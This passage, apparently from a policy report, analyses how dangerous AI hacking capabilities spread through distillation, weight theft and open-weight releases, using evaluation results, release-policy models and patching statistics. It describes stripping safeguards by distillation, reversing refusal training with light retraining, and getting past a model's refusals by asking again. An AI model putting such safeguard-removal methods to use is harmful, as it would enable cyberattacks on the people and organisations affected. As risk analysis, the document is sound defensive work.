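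The student model doesn't inherit the teacher's filters either. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued in an April 2026 memorandum that distillation doesn't reproduce a model's full capabilities but lets the copier strip out its security protocols. He also doubted that the copies would keep up, because developers were getting better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

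A developer that detects distillation can close the accounts involved to cut off new answers, but it can't retrieve the answers a rival has already collected or undo what the rival's model learned from them. If the rival then publishes the model's weights, nobody can take the copied skill back from the people who download them.

Detection is difficult because no single question looks wrong. In February 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, figures that Lawfare repeats. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. Developers therefore look for accounts that behave alike and for things an ordinary customer rarely does, such as using a new account to its limit from the first day.

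### The September 2026 advisory

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used intermediaries to get around regional restrictions and hide their identities. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

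The agencies accused Moonshot of using "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3, whose weights it published in July. If this is correct, answers from a model that Anthropic had protected with filters, including one against distillation, helped train a model that anyone can download.

The timing limits how much Fable 5 could have contributed to Kimi K3. Excluding the June suspension, Moonshot had at most about five weeks of access before publishing the model. That is long enough to collect many answers for the last stages of training, but most of Kimi K3's ability probably came from elsewhere. The skills the agencies list for Moonshot and DeepSeek include mathematics, software engineering and legal work, but not breaking into software.

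Some details of the advisory look wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI and Anthropic released those two models in August and September 2025, months after R1 first appeared. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or confused the dates. The discrepancy doesn't refute the main accusation, which the American developers had already made with their own figures, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory's finer details.

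Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. The practice is indeed common and not in itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms, and a company that opens thousands of accounts under false identities goes beyond normal research practice.

People also disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view better fits the Kimi K3 dates and the fact that distillation requires a strong student model and engineers to train it. American companies have a commercial reason to prefer the first explanation. An analyst named Qian, quoted by ASIS International, observes that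 such beliefs shape US policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

Better detection at a few American companies could keep a dangerous skill contained for much longer if distillation is the main cause of its spread. If distillation is a minor cause, even perfect detection would delay the spread only slightly, because the Chinese developers would develop the skill on their own.

### Controls for each route

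Developers have some defences against borrowed access, such as phishing-resistant sign-in and, for GPT-6 Cyber, approved networks. These stop a stranger with a stolen password but would do much less against a contractor's employee who signs in properly from an approved office and shares the session with friends. To catch that person, the developer has to give each user a separate account, compare the account's activity with the work the contractor was hired for, and end access when the job ends. Developers could also require partners to vet their own suppliers, which would have been relevant in April.

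RAND recommends keeping fewer copies of the weights, in fewer places, with fewer people able to reach them. It also recommends programmes to detect insider threats and, as the technology matures, hardware that keeps weights encrypted even while the model is running. Developers can also limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights, as Anthropic said in 2025 it was doing. If the weights fill one terabyte, a thief could copy them in 17 minutes over a connection that carries a gigabyte per second. With a limit of one megabyte per second, the copy would take more than 11 days, and the security team would have a reasonable chance of noticing. A fairly tight limit is practical because answers to customers are mostly text and take up little room.

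These measures slow down research, and researchers will ask for exceptions. One of the better reasons to grant one is that outside testers need to examine a model's internals, but they should do that work on the developer's secure computers rather than receive a copy of the weights.

The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend countering distillation by improving detection, sharing intelligence between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Sharing intelligence is the most promising measure, because a campaign spread over several developers and cloud services may look unremarkable to each one. The White House has promised to share what it knows and help companies coordinate, though Lawfare's writers doubted that the plan would worry China's AI laboratories.

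Altered answers are harder to justify. They could make a stolen data set much less valuable, since the distiller would not know which answers to throw away. But some suspected distillers will be honest customers with unusual habits, such as a university running thousands of test questions, and they would not know that their answers were worse. Anthropic's apps tell users when a filter has moved them from Fable 5 to a weaker model. A developer that secretly degrades its answers gives no such warning, so an engineer or a doctor might act on a degraded answer.

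## When other models reach the same capability

A developer can restrict only its own model, so it could stop every leak and still fail to contain a dangerous capability. Other companies can reach the same capability through ordinary research, as OpenAI did within weeks of Anthropic's April announcement. On the expert-level tasks in AISI's cyber tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Unlike Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 was available to the public.

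OpenAI kept GPT-5.5's weights private, which let it filter requests and ban users. A company that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up both controls over that model. How long a capability stays contained therefore depends heavily on how soon an open-weight model has it too.

### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

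AISI tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks such as finding flaws and attacking websites. The easiest tasks suited a technically trained person with little security experience, and the hardest needed an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, including Claude Opus 4.6. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

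AISI also had the models attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even when new. The upper figure of seven months therefore describes the best open-weight model, and others trailed by more.

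AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) separately found that GLM-5.2 had similar cyber abilities to Opus 4.6, which supports the shorter lag.

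The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. AISI estimated the costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other providers, so real costs may differ.

| What AISI priced | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One network attack of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
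| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

One network attack with Opus costs as much as about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The lower price doesn't help an attacker if all 70 attempts get stuck at the same step. But both models solve the easier tasks every time, so using DeepSeek saves money on them, and those are the tasks an opportunist is most likely to attempt in bulk.

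AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its result whether open-weight models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. One had done so by December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Moonshot's new model as the first open-weight model to reach that level on three new simulated networks.

Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed an attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two when the models started inside a network with antivirus software on every machine. In a harder version, the models started outside with no passwords and only a deliberately vulnerable website to attack. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts, while Mythos 5's best attempt ended two steps short of completing the attack. With so few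 attempts, these differences could easily be due to chance.

Each successful Kimi run cost about $42. If the failed attempts cost the same, an attacker would have spent about $140 per success on the first network and $420 on the second, which is very little for control of a company's computers.

The third network had no planted weaknesses, and both models failed on it in all 12 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved it in every run they completed. AISI thinks open-weight models will probably match today's best closed models during 2027, so a model that can break into a network with no known weaknesses may be available for download within about a year.

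AISI concluded that the lag was roughly unchanged. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro four and a half months after Mythos 5 and published its weights at about five months, in November. Defenders had about as much warning as before, but the skill was much more dangerous.

These figures cover only computer security. In tests of simulated intelligence work and weapons development, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that open-weight models typically performed between the company's mid-range Sonnet models and its Mythos class.

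### Anthropic's forecast

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release the models without safeguards against misuse. That period began on 2 December 2026 and ends in June 2027.

The first such models arrived well before December. GPT-5.5 had already matched Mythos Preview on AISI's expert tasks when Anthropic made the forecast. On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic later judged that GLM-5.3 had Mythos-class hacking abilities and weak safeguards, as Ahmed reported in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (2026).

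Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for stricter controls, so its judgement needs outside support. Some comes from Epoch AI, whose researchers used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox, according to *Was I wrong about open models &amp; cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). AISI judged Kimi K3.1 Pro, not GLM-5.3, to be the first open-weight model at Mythos 5's level. Anthropic and AISI could both be right, because Mythos Preview was older than Mythos 5, and a model can be excellent at exploiting a single flaw without being able to sustain a long attack.

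By early December, at least three companies besides Anthropic (OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot) had a model at about this level on at least one serious test, and Google probably did too. Whether that counts as "many" is debatable, but the first of these models arrived, if anything, sooner than forecast. The forecast's warning about safeguards has also come true.

### Downloading Kimi K3 and running it

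Moonshot put an earlier model, Kimi K3, online on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. The weights are a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*) and fit on an ordinary portable hard drive. Running the model is much harder than storing it, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors.

That is a recommendation rather than a strict minimum. Twenty processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each could barely hold the weights, leaving almost no memory for running the model. Even Moonshot didn't have enough hardware to meet demand, and it stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

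A criminal who can't afford such hardware can still use the model, because other companies can host it and sell access. The criminal can choose whichever host checks its customers least.

Moonshot has some influence over these hosts. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that the licence requires certain hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with the company. Moonshot could use those agreements to require screening for misuse. But the condition doesn't apply to internal use, and a criminal group running its own copy would ignore the licence anyway.

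The hardware requirement may hurt small defenders more. A hospital might want an open-weight model so its confidential records never leave the building. If it can't afford the processors, it has to send the records to an outside host and loses much of the benefit of open weights. Smaller versions of a model can help both the hospital and the lone criminal. Commey notes that DeepSeek published six alongside its R1 model in January 2025.

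Kimi K3 also shows that outsiders can test a model before its weights are public. Moonshot was already offering the model as a hosted service, so the British and American institutes were able to test it and publish *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights came out.

On ExploitBench, which is built from flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running an attacker's own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The leading American models, with their safeguards off, achieved it in an average of 20 tasks. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

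These results were useful, timely and fairly reassuring. They were also preliminary, and the institutes ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They did not report testing a retrained version, which is what a serious attacker would use. If the results had been alarming, the institutes would have had four days to persuade Moonshot, a company in Beijing, to change its plans.

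### What happens to the safeguards

Anyone who runs a copy of an open-weight model can leave out the developer's filters and monitoring. Refusal training is part of the weights, but AISI warns that people with the weights can often reverse it easily. They do this by training the model a little more on examples in which it complies.

Attackers have rarely needed to go to that trouble with recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, mostly those that involved figuring out how a program works without its source code, but AISI got past this by asking again. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing in AISI's network tests, even though AISI used it exactly as Moonshot sold it.

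Z.ai made more of an effort with GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report that it added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. They quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. This is progress, but the screening and monitoring apply only to people who use the model through Z.ai or a host that installs them, and two weeks is very little time to build refusals that survive retraining.

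Removable safeguards still have some value, because a bored teenager using a hosted copy may give up after a refusal, even if a criminal group wouldn't. Developers should include these safeguards, as long as nobody counts them as protection against skilled attackers when deciding whether to publish.

### What developers can do before publishing weights

The best time to limit an open-weight model is before anyone else has a copy. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns the skill and attackers have nothing to unlock. In October, Moonshot announced that it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive abilities before publishing the model's weights (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

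Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at hacking as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it this skill. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

Moonshot then compared this model with one it had trained without the removals. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to run its own code on the target despite the software's usual protections. The model trained without the removals succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version on 81.0%.

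The released model thus failed twice as often, but it still solved four tasks out of five. Nobody outside Moonshot can check the figures, because the test is internal, but the company deserves credit for publishing a comparison that makes its own safeguard look weak. The result fits the view of Carlini and colleagues that hacking skill comes largely from general coding ability. If so, a developer can't remove much more of that skill without making the model worse at programming. Removing data may work better for skills that depend on specialised facts, such as how to grow a particular pathogen.

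An attacker with the weights and enough processors can also put the missing material back by training the model on books, courses and reports on computer security, which are easy to obtain. A developer should therefore change a copy of the model as an attacker might, by removing its refusals and training it on dangerous tasks, and then test the result. Commey notes that OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss models with this kind of retraining before it published them in 2025.

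If the retrained copy stays below the danger threshold, the developer has much better evidence than any refusal rate. But the test shows only what one team achieved with the methods of the time. Attackers can keep trying for years with better tools, and the developer can't withdraw the weights if they succeed. An open-weight release therefore needs a wider safety margin than a hosted one. Moonshot measured 81% for Kimi K3.1 Pro before any hostile retraining, which leaves no obvious margin.

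### The marginal-risk argument

Moonshot's justification for the release was that Kimi K3.1 Pro remained behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. This is a version of a common argument based on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with other tools. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. We should judge a release by the harm it adds to what would have happened anyway.
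2. People who want this capability can already get it elsewhere.
3. What they can get elsewhere is about as useful to them.
4. So this release adds little harm.

The first premise is hard to deny, and developers of closed models use it too. In June, for example, Anthropic responded to the ban on Fable 5 by showing that cheaper models could find the same flaws.

The second premise is often true of state agencies but false of opportunists, who may have no comparable model until somebody publishes one. Giving a single answer for all "people" hides this difference.

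Moonshot's version is weakest in its third premise. Kapoor and colleagues, whose framework Commey builds on, also hold that an open model's risk has to be measured against its substitutes. They say that open models differ from hosted ones in that users can customise them and nobody can monitor them well, and that these two features produce both the benefits and the harms of open models.

The proprietary models in Moonshot's comparison run behind their developers' safeguards, and customers can't retrain them freely or use them unobserved, which weakens the comparison. For an ordinary criminal, the existing substitute for Kimi K3.1 Pro is Fable 5 with its filters on. That is a much less capable hacking tool than Mythos 5, which Kimi K3.1 Pro matched in AISI's tests.

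Moonshot would have a better case if it pointed to GLM-5.3, which anyone could already download and modify. If Anthropic is right about GLM-5.3, criminals could write serious exploits with open weights before Kimi K3.1 Pro existed. The new model would then mainly add the ability to carry out long attacks, plus whatever it saves in time and money.

Defenders gain from the same features. When Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 on their own computers to investigate the July break-in, no outside company saw the evidence. Moonshot also argues that open access helps teams check old code that rarely gets a security review. A fair assessment would subtract these benefits, but nobody has measured them well.

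### How the accepted level rises

Even if the argument is sound for each release, it can fail over a series of them. Suppose each new open-weight model makes attackers 10% more effective than the last. Every developer can truthfully say that its release adds little. But after eight releases, attackers are more than twice as effective as before, and nobody has decided that the total increase is acceptable.

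Moonshot's rule always allows an open-weight model to be three months behind the public frontier, so the permitted level of danger rises as fast as the frontier does. The rule sets no level of danger at which the company would stop releasing models.

A supporter could reply that a higher level does little damage if the world copes with it. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold and that little had visibly changed in the month after its weights came out. He also suggested that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos's own weights had leaked in April.

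A wave of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". In his later article, Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He pointed out that finding an exploit is only one stage of an attack. Someone using Epoch AI's Firefox exploit would still have to get victims to visit the malicious website.

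His evidence counts against the most alarming predictions, but it is much weaker evidence about what would have happened in April. Glasswing's partners had been repairing software for four months by the time GLM-5.3 appeared, and Anthropic says they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. A leak in April would have given attackers the same tool before most of that work was done.

The opposite error, dismissing a threat on too little evidence, is also easy to make. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* replies that the alarm may exceed the threat, and cites Kimi K3's failure to run its own code in any ExploitBench task. But Brockman was responding to GLM-5.3, a newer model from another company, so Kimi K3's low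 score doesn't settle whether his warning was exaggerated.

### When a rival releases first

A developer can keep the accepted level of risk from drifting upwards by comparing every model with the same fixed baseline. The policies that METR collected in 2025 use different baselines. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's threshold in this area uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Under either definition, the release of an equally dangerous model a month earlier does not lower a new model's assessed risk.

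Meta's threshold is whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model no longer meets that threshold once a rival's model offers the same help. The threshold therefore counts only marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what is already available, so a single reckless release by another company could put Meta's next model below it.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies include explicit exceptions for this situation. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic may lower its required safeguards if a competitor passes a threshold without equivalent ones, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would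 then be small. If it does so, it promises to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

These exceptions are understandable, since a company that keeps strict filters on a skill anyone can download mostly inconveniences its own customers. Requiring a public announcement helps because it exposes the company's reasoning to criticism. But the company that wants to relax its safeguards also decides whether the rival's model is comparable, and the case of GLM-5.3 shows how much people can disagree about that.

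By 2026, comparing a model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, no longer shows whether withholding it would prevent any harm. Companies could publish how much help their model gives beyond the best existing open-weight model and how much it gives beyond the tools available on a fixed date. The difference between the two figures would show how far the accepted level of help had risen.

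### Slowing replication with chip controls

Governments can also try to delay rival models by limiting access to the advanced chips used to train them. The United States requires licences for many exports of such chips, and has changed the rules several times. In January 2026 it began case-by-case reviews of sales to China of chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200, instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to Commey, it confirmed in May that other advanced chips still needed a licence anywhere in the world if the buyer was headquartered in China.

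A Chinese company can also rent computing power from a data centre abroad, so no chip has to enter China. Controls on chip sales are therefore much less effective unless they also cover rented computing power.

If chip controls doubled the time between a company's releases from six months to a year, they might add roughly three months to its average lag. AISI measures the lag when a new model appears, but the lag grows until the next one. If a company's models are five months behind on release and a new one appears every six months, its best model is eight months behind on average. With a year between releases, the average rises to 11 months, or more if the shortage of chips also makes each new model weaker. However, other Chinese companies may publish models in between, and three months is a modest gain for a policy that also slows work on medicine and education.

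Chip controls can't do anything about weights that are already public. Commey observes that they may slow the training of a future model but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. They could also encourage publication, because a company without enough chips to serve its customers, as Moonshot was in July, has a good commercial reason to release the weights and let others run the model.

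## How much time containment buys defenders

Chip controls, vetting and filters can only delay the spread of a dangerous capability. Whether the delay improves security depends on who is delayed and what defenders do in the meantime. Delaying a criminal group for a year helps a lot if software maintainers spend that year repairing their code. If the group finds another model within a month, while most maintainers still have no access, the delay helps very little.

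### Who waits longer for a substitute

Commey built a mathematical model of this comparison. When a developer restricts an AI model, the people it shuts out look for a substitute, such as a rival's model or a stolen copy. Sophisticated attackers find one at a rate of λ_S per year, and ordinary defenders at a rate of λ_D. The average wait is 1/λ years, so a rate of 2 means six months. Commey assumes that a group's chance of success each month doesn't depend on how long it has been looking, so the chance that it still has nothing after *t* years is e^(−λt).

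Commey then adds up how long each group has the capability, giving less weight to later years. With a discount rate of ρ per year, the total is λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)). This total rises with λ, so restriction gives attackers more time with the capability than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D.

In Commey's main example, attackers gain access at a rate of 0.95 per year (λ_S) and defenders at 0.70 (λ_D), so attackers wait a little over a year on average and defenders about 17 months. With ρ at 0.35, attackers end up with the equivalent of 2.09 years of access and defenders with 1.90, compared with 2.86 for someone who had the model from the first day. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real rates. But attackers are plausibly faster, since a state agency can steal weights or train its own model and a small hospital can't.

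The comparison leaves out opportunistic attackers, who rarely have any substitute, so their λ is close to zero. After a year of restriction in Commey's example, the chance of still lacking the capability is 39% for sophisticated attackers, 50% for defenders and nearly 100% for opportunists. Immediate release would help defenders more than sophisticated attackers, but it would help opportunists most, so the comparison is not enough reason for the developer to release the model.

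A capability may also be more useful for attack than for defence. Commey describes a case in which attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use out of the model. In that case, release after a year still adds slightly more to attackers' abilities than to defenders'. A developer that restricts a model unnecessarily can also release it a month later, but it can't take back weights it has published.

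The case for restricting a model is weakest against a state that already has an equivalent one. Restriction takes nothing from that state and may deprive its targets of a defensive tool, so the developer has to justify it entirely by the other misuse it prevents.

### The chance that a head start works

In a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model immediately and the public gets it after τ years. The head start works only if those defenders put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release.

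Suppose defenders deploy fixes at a rate of μ per year. The probability density for finishing at time *t* is μe^(−μt), and the chance that attackers still have no substitute by then is e^(−λ_S t). Multiplying the two and adding up the results from the start of the window to its end gives the chance of success:

P = μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The first factor, μ/(μ + λ_S), is the chance that defenders would win the race if it had no time limit. The factor in brackets is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

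| Situation | μ | λ_S | τ (years) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick repairs, one-year window | 2.5 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Quick repairs, three-month window | 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Slow repairs and fast attackers, one-year window | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0.11 |

When repairs are quick, defenders need just under five months on average to finish them, and attackers need a little over a year to find a substitute. A one-year containment window then gives defenders a 70% chance of finishing before the window closes and before attackers find a substitute. A three-month window reduces this chance to 42%, mainly because many defenders run out of time. Even an unlimited window would give them only a 72% chance.

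When repairs are slow and attackers are fast, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. With no time limit, defenders would finish first one time in nine, because 0.5/(0.5 + 4) is 1/9. There is a 99% chance that one side, usually the attackers, finishes within a year, so extending the window to two years or even twenty can't raise the defenders' chance above 11%. Faster repairs, at the quick rate of 2.5 per year, would raise it to 38% in the same one-year window.

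### Comparing four release policies

Commey uses a fuller version of the model to compare permanent controlled access, a defender-first window, immediate release of the weights with safeguards, and immediate release with minimal restrictions. The model weighs the benefits of access against expected harm, the downsides of delay, and irreversible losses. In the main example, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation, partly because it is close to the two-year limit set for the calculation.

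Since the inputs are guesses, Commey varied thirteen of them together in 2,048 combinations and recorded which policy did best in each, then repeated this with wider ranges for every input.

| Policy | Share of wins, main ranges | Share of wins, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | about 24% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
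| Open weights, minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These shares count combinations of inputs, so they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose and are not the probabilities that each policy is right. With the wider ranges, controlled access almost ties for first place, but with the narrower ones it comes first in only 7.7% of combinations. The defender-first window came first in 642 combinations, but its margin was negligible in 118 of them.

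The results are more useful for showing which disagreements matter. Controlled access won 2.5% of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse, but 38.2% of those with the most. It won about twice as often when attackers were slow to find substitutes as when they were fast. The assumed benefits of open access affected the results even more, so two people who agree about attackers could still disagree about release because they value privacy, competition or local control differently.

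The comparison is less helpful for judging what Anthropic did, because a window in Commey's model always ends when the weights are published. Anthropic instead followed its restricted release with Fable 5, a hosted, filtered model that it could still withdraw. This gives opportunists much less than published weights would.

### Leaks, bad fixes and shared releases

The window formula treats all the selected defenders as one representative defender. It doesn't account for patches that don't work, partners that work at different speeds, or leaks from admitted users, such as the one that let outsiders use Mythos Preview.

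Commey combines independent routes to a capability by adding their rates, so leaks are fairly easy to include. Suppose each of 50 partners has a 1% chance per year of letting in a capable attacker. Leaks then add about 0.5 to λ_S, and the chance of success in the one-year example with quick repairs falls from 70% to 62%. With 200 partners it falls to 46%. These estimates are pessimistic, because most outsiders who get in will not be capable attackers, and 200 partners should protect much more software than 50. Even so, a larger programme has less time to work with.

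The assumption that each group finds a substitute independently is harder to fix. When Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, every attacker and defender with suitable hardware could get them the same day. The outcome then depends on who can put the weights to use first. Commey tested a version of this in which both groups receive published weights together but need time to use them. Immediate release beat the defender-first window only if defenders put the weights to use faster than sophisticated attackers did.

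All these versions depend heavily on how fast defenders turn access into working protection. Commey had no measurements of this, but Project Glasswing and other programmes have since produced some evidence.

### What defenders found

On 22 May 2026, about six weeks after launching Glasswing, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Most partners had each found hundreds. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

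Some partners also quickly fixed what they found. Mozilla's tests of Mythos Preview turned up 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, all of which it fixed. With Opus 4.6 it had found less than a tenth as many in Firefox 148. The latest release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

Microsoft also began releasing more patches. In May, the company said it expected its monthly number of patches to "continue trending larger for some time", according to The Hacker News (2026). Krebs on Security (2026), in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, reported that the company fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume. A large company with these tools can evidently repair its own products very quickly, but its customers then have to test and install the fixes.

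Anthropic has not said how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws now have patches. Outsiders can't count the patches, because a company can repair its own software without announcing it. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that only Anthropic's work on open-source software is visible from outside. The best public figures therefore cover volunteers' projects, where repairs are probably slowest.

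### From a finding to an installed patch

A flaw reported by a model may not be real. Somebody has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists, and write a report that a maintainer can use. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to do this for open-source projects, though it sends some findings straight to maintainers, often at their request.

The maintainer then has to confirm the flaw, write a patch that doesn't break anything else, test it and publish it. Companies that use the code in their own products have to update those products, and their customers have to install the update. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) tracks the first part of this process. On 2 November it showed:

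| Stage | Open-source findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. Outside firms had reviewed only about one in six candidate flaws, and Anthropic had confirmed many flaws that it did not yet have the capacity to report. More reviewers would solve only part of the problem, because maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

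Writing a single patch need not take long. Anthropic said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. That average is probably too low, because the programme was too new for many slow repairs to have been finished. Even so, much of the delay seems to come from reports waiting for maintainers' attention. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

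A published patch also may not reach every supported version of a program. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses "backport gaps", where a project has fixed a flaw in its main code but not in a released version. Searching for these gaps used to be very hard and is now easy. Attackers can search too, and the fix in the main code shows them what to look for.

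Human review and repair are the slowest steps with public figures. Installation may be slower still, but Anthropic's dashboard doesn't measure it, and nobody has comparable figures. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic normally publishes a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. A hospital that installs updates once a quarter could easily still be exposed when the details are published.

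### The argument over 217 fixes

The security company VulnCheck drew a much harsher conclusion from Anthropic's records. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, counted 217 findings marked as fixed out of 37,966. Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. Poireault (2026) reported the count for a wider audience in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

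According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck's figure is much lower than the 629 patches on Anthropic's dashboard because VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a separate list of individual findings. The dashboard counts every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never replied to the report.

The choice of figure also changes the trend. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted in September that the dashboard already showed 421 patches while the ledger showed 202. By the dashboard's count, maintainers released 208 more patches over the next two months, not 15. Comparing fixes with all 37,966 candidates is also unfair, because a maintainer can't repair a flaw that nobody has reported.

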